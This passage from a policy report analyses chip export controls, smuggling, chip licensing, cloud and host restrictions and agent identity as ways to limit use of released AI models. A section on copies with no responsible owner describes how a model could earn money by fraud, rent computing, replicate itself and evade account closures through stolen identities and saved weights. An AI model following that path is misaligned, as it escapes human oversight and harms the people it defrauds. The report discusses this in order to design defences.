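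NVIDIA then sold China the H20, which does only 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed it in July, but China then restricted imports. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% payment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A House committee responded by voting 42–2 for a bill that would ban exports of the fastest chips to countries of concern and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. In March NVIDIA's chief executive said the company was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

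### Whether the controls limit running as well as training

Export rules measure chips mainly by their arithmetic performance, which matters more for training than for inference. Inference is often limited by memory, and the H20 has 96 GB of it, which it reads about a fifth faster than an H100 reads its own. According to Epoch AI's figures, total H20 sales are about 1.5 million. Grouped into eight-chip machines with 768 GB of memory per machine, those chips could run about 187,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, one per machine.

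Newer chips have made arithmetic capacity an even less reliable measure of the capacity for running agents. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

The controls do limit how many copies a country can run. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world total. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it was short of servers, although a surge in users partly caused the shortage.

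If each chip runs 25 agents, as assumed earlier, however, 2 million H100s could run 50 million agents. That may be too few to serve every Chinese business, but an army or intelligence service with priority access to the chips would need only a small share. Chinese companies can also use chips that stay abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia that year to train models there. The next section covers rented computing, including an American rule of November 2026.

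### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts with alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators miss.

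Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions. American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 when it counted Megaspeed's equipment. Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. At the other end of the scale, a student smuggled six A100s.

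Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling raises the price of chips, but not by enough to stop most buyers. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's chips cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million. In another, the price roughly doubled. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise openly.

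American enforcement depends heavily on informants and investigators. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still had to approve it.

### Chips that need continuing permission

Some researchers propose making chips depend on a licence that expires. Owners would have to keep renewing it, much as gun owners have to keep buying cartridges. The table compares this with two other proposed controls.

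| Proposal | What happens without approval | Who would hold the key | American legal status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | The chip stops or slows down | The chip maker or a government office | Apparently not required by any law |
| Location check | Nothing, unless a licence depends on passing | The chip maker, which gives each chip a secret code | One option in the Chip Security Act, a bill |
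| Limit on linking chips | Chips outside an approved group exchange data slowly | The chip maker or the company that builds the machines | Apparently not required by any law |

#### Expiring licences

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a chip licence could work like a temporary password. It would unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would slow or shut down until its operator obtained another licence.

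The effect of a chip licence depends on the unit it is measured in. An H100 running at full speed would use up a licence for 1.5 × 10^22 operations in about 90 days. The same licence could last for years on a chip serving one person, because that chip spends most of its time reading memory. To control the use of existing models, a regulator would have to limit memory transfers or set an expiry date.

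Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that existing chips could support a basic version within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The chips would need three security features, which Petrie calls relatively common: a block on firmware that the maker has not signed, a block on returning to older firmware, and protected memory so that an owner cannot reset the record of work done. No chip maker appears to have released such an update.

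#### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret code and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would prove that the chip was not in Beijing, over 4,000 km away. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away.

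Location checks are closer to use than expiring licences. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that could estimate where its chips were. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip, and the maker then knows only that it has stopped responding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends combining location checks with licences, and presents both as supplements to export controls that would reduce the number of usable smuggled chips. Location checks would not stop someone from running a downloaded model in an approved country.

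#### Limits on linking chips

In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a "fixed set" of chips that could exchange data at high speed only with one another. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of linked chips, so limiting each set to a few hundred would make training much harder. The 2022 export rule used a simpler version of this idea by capping the speed of links between chips. No manufacturer is known to sell fixed sets, which would need new security features in those links.

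This approach would do little about existing models. Kimi K3 needs only about twelve H200s, and 100,000 agents could run on 500 separate machines. Any limit low enough to stop someone from running a large model would also ban the eight-chip machines that universities and ordinary companies use.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Periodic audits at the buyer's premises could satisfy this requirement under the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

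Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters describe the Chip Security Act as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not mandate tracking technology or remote disabling, and that the department could waive some of its rules. Both accounts can be true because an auditor can verify a chip's location without modifying the chip.

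Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits at predictable times would let smugglers move evidence beforehand, and argues for random or short-notice inspections. A case in Epoch AI's report suggests that inspectors also need to know what to look for. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that NVIDIA staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order among its smuggling cases.

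The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and says NVIDIA put nothing in writing, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but the earlier report of NVIDIA's location software supports it.

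In November 2026 negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, and observers expected the final text in December. If passed, the bill would exempt chips sold for use inside the United States. The requirement would apparently apply to a chip already abroad only if its owner re-exported it or transferred it within the same country.

### Why chips already sold mostly lack these features

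Chip makers had little reason to add a feature that lets someone else block a chip's use, since most buyers would rather not have it. Many data-centre chips accept only signed firmware, because customers wanted protection against tampering, but they don't check for a licence. Adding that check requires the owner to install an update. Preventing a return to older firmware helps only after the owner has installed it.

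A chipmaker could pressure owners to install the new firmware by releasing software that works only with it. That might persuade a company that wants to run the latest models, but someone satisfied with an old model can keep using the chip, firmware and software that already run it.

A licence requirement would apply mostly to new chips. If every chip sold from 2027 needed a licence and total computing power doubled each year, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years, even if none had failed. A regulator could then limit most large-scale use, but older chips equivalent to up to 50 million H100s would still work without permission, and a criminal who needed only eight chips could look for them second-hand.

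### Objections and replies

In an August 2025 blog post, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The danger is serious because hospitals, banks and power companies may all depend on the same model of chip.

Supporters of expiring licences can reply that a chip stops when its licence runs out, so their design does not need a remote off switch. A thief who stole the licensing key could unlock chips but not turn them off. A thief who stole the key used to sign firmware could do more damage by installing code that disabled chips. Chipmakers already hold such keys, so licensing would not create this danger, though it would give attackers another reason to steal them.

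Ordinary users are more likely to face a failed renewal. If the licensing office lost its records or refused an application by mistake, a hospital's computers could stop. Longer licences would reduce this risk, but a stolen chip with a one-year licence could keep running for up to a year. A basic licence also does not distinguish between a chip that translates medical notes and one that looks for flaws in a browser. Petrie suggests, however, that licensing might allow chipmakers to sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. These customers would gain access to better chips, but a foreign office could later refuse to renew their licences.

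That dependence gives governments a reason to support rival chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. NVIDIA denied that its chips had such features. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei's sales of AI chips rose from about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 530,000 in 2025. Worldwide sales grew almost as fast, so Huawei's share stayed at around 4%. American export controls had already given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and it is hard to tell how much a licence requirement would add to it.

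Supporters of chip controls reply that a rival also needs advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies can withhold. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would tighten restrictions on some of the machines that print circuits on silicon and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). This could slow the development of chips for training new models. But a rival chip needs only enough memory and moderate speed to run a model that people have already downloaded, and those requirements will not increase.

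## Restricting cloud providers, model hosts and download sites

Most people who use a large open-weight model rent chips or pay a company that has them. An owner can run a chip until it fails, but a customer who rents one loses access when the contract ends or the cloud company closes the account. Rented computing is therefore a consumable for the customer, even though the chip is not. A cloud company can stop a copy of a model within hours by refusing to renew, unless the customer can move it to another company or a machine at home.

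### From a published file to a working service

A developer usually publishes weights on a download site, such as the American company Hugging Face or Alibaba's ModelScope. A holder who has downloaded the weights needs chips and serving software, such as vLLM, to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on the holder's own hardware, from managed hosting by another organisation. A holder can also rent machines from a cloud company and install the model on them.

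| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | How a user can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | The user's account or internet address, and the files downloaded | To carry a model or serve a user | Use another site or copy someone else's file |
| Authors of serving software | Usually nothing | To support a model in new versions | Keep an old version |
| Cloud company | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long | To rent chips to a customer | Rent elsewhere or buy chips |
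| Model host | Every request and answer | A request, a customer or a whole model | Use another host or run the model alone |

A cloud company learns much less than a model host does. Heavy, steady use of AI chips suggests that a customer is running a model, but not which model or for what purpose. Looking inside the rented machine would usually break the contract, and some chips can encrypt their work so that the cloud company cannot read it.

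Cost leads most users of large models to rely on a host. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues priced the eight H200 chips needed to run DeepSeek v3 at $256,000, excluding the servers. The same money would have bought about 230 billion output tokens at the prices they list for DeepSeek's own service.

Hosts can restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. They can screen requests and answers with a separate filter, which a customer cannot remove by altering the model. But many hosts offer the same open-weight models, so a customer refused by one host can try another or divide a suspicious task among several. Epoch AI's researchers developed their Firefox attacks through hosts. A request to find a browser flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or someone trying to fix the browser, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would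 also stop many defenders.

Investigators may find little evidence afterwards, because a host that has deleted a conversation can still tell them who paid for it but not what the customer asked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of controls on running AI models, reports that OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default and lets approved customers choose no retention, an option that businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want.

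### How much use passes through hosts

Nobody appears to publish a total for open-weight use, but the chip figures in earlier sections allow a rough estimate. If 10 million people each ran a model at home for an hour a day at 50 tokens per second, they would produce 1.8 trillion tokens a day, about as much as 2,100 eight-chip servers each generating 10,000 tokens per second around the clock.

At least 12 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. If only 1% of them served open-weight models, that would be 120,000 chips, or 15,000 servers. Home machines would then produce about an eighth of all open-weight output, or a little over a fifth if the servers were busy only half the time. Both the 10 million users and the 1% are guesses, and they probably overstate the share produced at home.

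The other 80% to 90% comes from data centres. It is harder to say how much of that passes through hosts, because many companies and universities run models on servers they own or rent, but hosts might handle anywhere from 40% to 80% of the total. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, most of which have open weights, accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts. The Chinese share is probably lower elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who shop around between models. The figure also excludes everyone who runs a model without a host.

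These are shares of output. Home machines could easily account for most of the copies in use, because a home machine usually serves one person while a host's copy serves hundreds. Pressure on hosts could therefore disrupt much ordinary use without affecting most copies. A fraudster who needs 8,000 messages a day can generate them on one gaming card and has more reason than most users to avoid a host that keeps records.

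### Removing models from download sites

Download sites can stop offering a model, but they cannot delete the copies people already have. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody shared them as a torrent, which lets people copy a file directly from one another's computers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but a torrent doesn't need a website to store the file.

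Models removed from one site can also reappear on another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

The size of the largest models does little to prevent copying. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,560 GB, which a person with a 100-megabit home connection could download in a day and a half. Thousands of people have copies of a popular model within days, and any of them can upload it again under another name. Removing a model from a download site probably works best when the model is an altered one that few people have found, such as one tuned to produce abusive images. Removal can then prevent most later downloads, and casual users may not look for the model elsewhere.

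In September 2026 NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. The purchase would put the largest designer of AI chips in charge of the best-known site for downloading models. American officials would gain little legal power, since Hugging Face is already an American company. But they could exert more pressure, because NVIDIA depends on export licences and might not want to quarrel with the government over one model. NVIDIA also sells more chips when more people run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep many models on the site. Chinese developers could publish on ModelScope if Hugging Face refused their models.

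### Customer checks by cloud companies

"Know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies whose customers rent enough computing to develop an advanced model. The companies would identify these customers, keep records on them and report the risky ones to the government, which could then restrict particular customers instead of whole countries.

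Heim and other researchers developed the idea in 2024. In Ansari's summary, cloud companies could act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A company would protect its customers' models from theft, record who used its chips, check what customers told the government about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

These proposals suit training better than inference. Training a leading model means renting thousands of chips for months, which few customers do. Ansari points out that inference instead produces huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 14 million H100-hours even at full speed, more than 40,000 times the 330 chip-hours that one Firefox attack used. A company that reported only customers training at that scale would not report the attacker.

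Checking every customer would cover small users too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department appears never to have finalized the proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. Since January 2026, the department has attached a condition to some exports of H200-class chips to China. According to the National Law Review, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The promise does not cover models that anyone can already download.

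An identity check on every account would have much the same weakness as California's checks on ammunition buyers. It could stop a customer who appears on a list, but an attacker could use a stolen identity or ask a friend with a clean record to open the account. The check might be more useful for investigation, because if police traced an attack to a rented server, the cloud company's records would give them a name to start from, as ammunition records did in Sacramento.

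### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now regulates some rented computing through its export controls. In October 2023 it barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies unable to buy the chips seemed free to rent time on them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

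*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from certain countries. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do.

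The bureau announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an "interim final" rule, it applies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres already providing more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

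#### What the threshold allows

The threshold is 12 million total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, which would fill 93 eight-chip servers.

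WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low. An earlier American rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. 750 chips is very few for training a leading model, but each of the 93 servers, if built with H200s, has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model. At 200 agents per server, they could run about 18,600 agents. A Chinese company could rent all 93 servers from one foreign data centre without triggering the new requirement, if the data centre had no other customers from the listed countries.

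The limit covers all the computing that such customers receive at one data centre or across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system. The limit is therefore hard to avoid when training a model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could apparently rent 93 servers from each of ten unconnected data centres and run 186,000 agents in total, although investigators would notice ten contracts more easily than one.

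The rule may do more to delay new models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. A licensing requirement might have prevented or slowed that. But Moonshot published the weights in July, and the rule does not stop anyone who has downloaded them from running them on a suitable machine. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes a January 2025 American control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The government had not enforced that control.

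#### Chips already installed

Unlike most controls in earlier sections, the rule covers part of the legacy stock of chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them to supply the listed customers above the threshold. The bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips do not move.

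The penalty may be weak, however. A data centre that was already serving these customers and fails to get a licence will "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to keep buying American chips. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

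#### Checking a customer's customers

Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership and control. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so an exporter cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. If a data centre won't or can't supply the information, the bureau will presume the exporter knew about the restricted use.

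The checks can extend to a customer's own customers. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also counts computing rented by a company from an unlisted country if that company uses it to supply AI models to a Chinese company. A host in Singapore that rents 1,000 chips to run Kimi K3 for Chinese businesses could put its cloud provider over the threshold.

Fedasiuk thinks compliance can be as simple as collecting basic customer information, and that the effect will depend on enforcement. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden. Both may be right, because a large cloud company already knows most of its big customers, while a small data centre may struggle to find out who controls a newly registered foreign company. Customers trying to evade the rules would therefore look for small data centres with this problem.

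#### Doubts about legal authority

The bureau had previously advised companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented computing but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that the bureau had thought it needed a new law. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered a similar control in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

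The bureau now also claims that some past rentals were already illegal. In its view, a data centre that gave more than half its computing to a Chinese company had received its chips "for" that company, which the 2023 rule prohibited. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. A court could reject them and still uphold the limits on future chip exports, which rest on a much older power. The legal risk is greater when the bureau tries to regulate how a foreign company uses chips it bought lawfully.

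### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an order by letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic suspended access. According to the National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

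The department published neither letter. It made Fable 5 unavailable to most of the world for 19 days without inspecting any user's computer. None of the historical complement controls worked nearly as fast. Iran was still flying F-14s decades after losing its supplier, but a business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model almost immediately.

A similar order would have had much less effect on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.AI released in the same month. If the Commerce Department had told American hosts to stop offering it, many businesses would have had the inconvenience of switching to a foreign host or running the model themselves, which takes a few hours to set up on a rented server. People who had already installed it would have been unaffected.

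The suspension may also have made open weights more attractive. French President Emmanuel Macron warned American leaders at the G7 summit in June that the power to "turn off the switch" would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. A foreign company that fears another suspension has a reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, even a slightly worse one. Frequent suspensions of hosted models could therefore enlarge the stock of downloaded models, which the government cannot suspend.

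### How well the available controls would work

Ansari's review examines twenty controls that could apply when someone runs a model. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, such as which model produced an answer. The other seven restrict use, for example through filters, usage limits or suspension.

Ansari rated how close each control is to use, relying mainly on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and less on Amazon's. Fifteen of the twenty controls use technology that at least one large company already sells or operates. Two need a few years of engineering, two need longer research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

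The review then assesses whether each control would work against twelve kinds of opponent, who differ in resources and in whether they develop, operate, use or alter the model. The table shows four of the twelve.

| Opponent | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| Operator with a state's resources | 0 |

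The last row is zero because most of the controls need the operator's cooperation, and a state can run the model on its own machines, without filters or usage records. Ansari rates seventeen controls inadequate against such an operator and three partly effective. Even three seems generous, because one of them is a usage limit. Ansari reasons that an operator must use a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but an army that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre does not need one.

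These ratings are judgements based mostly on documents, not test results. "Deployable" means that a company offers the underlying technology, which may have been designed for billing and never tried as a regulatory control. A second person rated seven of the twenty controls for readiness, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. That is reasonable agreement on a small sample, but the second person did not rate how well the controls work against opponents, and the most important conclusions depend on those ratings.

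The choice of companies also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI mainly host their own closed models, and Google and Amazon are large, cautious businesses. A small host competing on price to serve open-weight models may have weaker filters and keep fewer records. Ansari excludes models running on home computers from the readiness ratings, noting that they have no shared system for monitoring them. For a legacy stock of downloaded models, the fifteen available controls are therefore best understood as controls on hosts.

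Some rate limits are too loose to prevent small-scale harm. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests per minute, according to Ansari, which would permit up to 72,000 short requests a day if no other limit applied.

### Copies with no responsible owner

A copy running with no responsible owner would depend on rented computing more than most holders do, because it could not easily buy and install a machine. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has analysed how such copies might spread. In its scenario, a model earns money, perhaps through fraud, then rents chips and starts more copies of itself. METR found no decisive obstacle to this once models are capable enough, and thought that authorities might struggle to find copies spread across many small groups of chips.

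The copies would have to keep paying rent. At $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $576 a day. If it runs 200 copies, each has to earn about $2.90 a day, but a single copy that needs the whole server has to earn all $576. If a shortage made computing ten times as expensive, the 200 copies would each need about $29 a day. The copies are more like a militia that needs regular deliveries of ammunition than a criminal who needs one box, so customer checks and higher prices would hinder them more than someone planning a single attack.

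A check at the start of a rental might not be enough. A copy could use stolen identity documents, pay a person to open the account, or break into someone else's server. Stolen computing costs the copy nothing, although the server's owner may notice an unusual bill. The copy would also need a way to receive and spend money. The next section covers checks by banks and other outside services.

Cloud companies would have the best chance of stopping such copies while they were still few. RAND has examined last-resort measures against AI systems that have escaped human control, including shutting down large parts of the internet and using a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics. These measures would do enormous damage and might still fail. Closing a cloud account does almost no damage, even if the company does it by mistake.

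Closing one cloud account stops only the AI copies running on it. If a copy has already saved its weights elsewhere and opened an account with another company, it can start again within hours. Cloud companies would need to warn one another quickly and in enough detail to recognise the same operator under a different name, but no country appears to require this.

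## Restricting the tools and services a model can reach

Hosts and cloud companies have no control over a copy of a model running on its owner's computer. But the owner may want that copy to send email, move money or order laboratory supplies, and each of these involves another organisation that can refuse. This works against any model, old or new, because a bank or supplier can judge the request without knowing what produced it.

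### What tools add

A model by itself only turns input into output. To make an agent, a developer adds software, often called a harness, that looks for instructions in the output, such as a search query or a piece of code. The harness carries out each instruction and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is finished.

A search tool lets an agent use facts that were not in the model's training data, and code execution lets it calculate exactly and test its own programs. It can fill in forms with a browser and contact people through an email account. With a payment account or credentials for a cloud service, it can buy things, including more computing, and an account with a laboratory supplier gives it access to physical materials.

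Access to data and tools greatly improves open-weight models at some kinds of work. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested models on 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 passed 26.7% of the tasks from prior knowledge and 81.3% with data and tools. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, rose from 24% to 56%. That is slightly higher than the score of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, which passed 50.7% without data or tools, but a five-point gap means little with so few tasks. The test added data and tools together, so it doesn't separate their effects, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out independently.

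*JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, found a similar effect. GLM 5.3 Flash gained 29.9 points from tools, more than any other model. With tools, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. Denying tools to people who hold open-weight models, if feasible, would therefore remove much of those models' capability.

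### Offline tools and gatekept services

Whether anyone can deny a tool depends on where it runs.

| Tool | Where it runs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Owner's machine | Nobody |
| Search of downloaded documents | Owner's machine | Nobody, once the owner has the files |
| Web search | Search company's machines | The search company |
| Browser | Owner's machine, using pages from websites | Each website |
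| Email | Email providers' machines | The sender's provider or the recipient's |
| Payment account | Bank or payment company | The bank or payment company |
| Cloud credentials | Cloud company's machines | The cloud company |
| Laboratory order | Supplier's premises | The supplier |

Models do much of their work with tools that can run offline. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) recorded how three closed models used tools on scientific tasks, and 78.5% of their 1,116 tool calls ran Python code, which any home computer can do. The true offline share may differ, because the test only simulated web searches and a Python program can contact an outside service. *E-Bench* (2026) found that models made far fewer calls to other tools when they could run code, since one block of code can replace a long series of calls.

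A home machine can also run a capable agent. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks. A 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which can run on a Mac, matched GPT-5 overall, within the study's margin of 10 percentage points. GPT-5 was better at long planning tasks, but neither model was reliable at them.

Users can replace some online services with offline copies. In *JFinBench*, agents consulted e-Gov, the Japanese government's database of laws, more often than any other source. The government could block agents from the website, but a user could download the laws beforehand, and using the copy would not deplete it. A user can't stockpile payments or deliveries this way, because another party has to act each time. Whoever controls access to services therefore has much more power over an agent's actions in the outside world than over the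 information it can find.

### Identifying the agent and its operator

A service can't identify who is behind a request from the name an agent gives itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which network logs show an intruding agent that calls itself a version of Claude. The name doesn't indicate who was running the agent, and it doesn't prove that the agent used Anthropic's model, because anyone can put that name in a request.

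Signed web requests offer better evidence. A full system would work like this:

1. The operator registers with an issuer, which checks a passport or company record and gives the agent an identifier.
2. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the issuer publishes.
3. The software uses the private key to sign each web request, including the time and the site's address.
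4. The site checks the signature against the public key. A match shows that somebody with the private key sent the request and that nobody altered what they signed.
5. If the agent causes harm, the site reports the identifier, and the issuer can cancel it or tell the police who registered it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so a website can confirm that they came from OpenAI's service. However, the signature does not identify the customer who gave the instructions.

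The link to a responsible person is less developed. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each record would include the agent's name, the model and version it uses, and its human operator. But a signature can't confirm which model the agent is running, because the operator can use the same key with a different model.

Many services already give agents access tokens, temporary codes that let software act for a particular user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that OAuth tokens, a common kind, do not link an agent's activity across services or link the agent to the sub-agents it creates. A shared identifier could do both, which would help investigators when an agent has divided a harmful task among sub-agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one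 organisation's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Investigators could follow an agent between services only with a global identifier or a way of matching local ones.

None of this affects someone who runs a downloaded model and sends unsigned requests. To a website, these can look like requests from a person with a browser. To block them, the website would have to refuse all unsigned requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is harder for services that deal with other software as well as agents. An online shop that refused every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its customers. Banks are better placed because they already identify their customers and can hold an account's owner responsible whether a person or a program used it.

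The laws and technical standards are also incomplete. *AI Identity* (2026) found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents, no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and no technical standard covering the whole chain from a person to an agent and its sub-agents. *How to Count AIs* considers licensing agents for sensitive work such as finance or medicine, which would require every interaction to be traceable to a licensed provider. Such a rule could shut out people who run their own models, whether or not they are careful.

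### Permissions and limits set by the service

A service can limit what an account does without knowing whether a person or an agent is using it. When a user connects an agent, the service can issue a token that permits only some actions, such as reading email but not sending it. At each request, the service checks that the token is still valid and covers the action. It then applies its own limits and may ask the user to confirm anything unusual. The user or the service can cancel the token at any time.

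Limits work best against harm that takes many requests. Google lets a free Gmail account send about 500 emails a day. A fraudster with a gaming card could write 8,000 messages a day but would need 16 accounts to send them, and Google can look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A single fraudulent bank transfer, by contrast, fits within any limit that ordinary customers would accept. Banks can instead hold a large payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. These checks are weaker when a criminal has taken over someone's account, because the criminal's agent then has all the owner's permissions.

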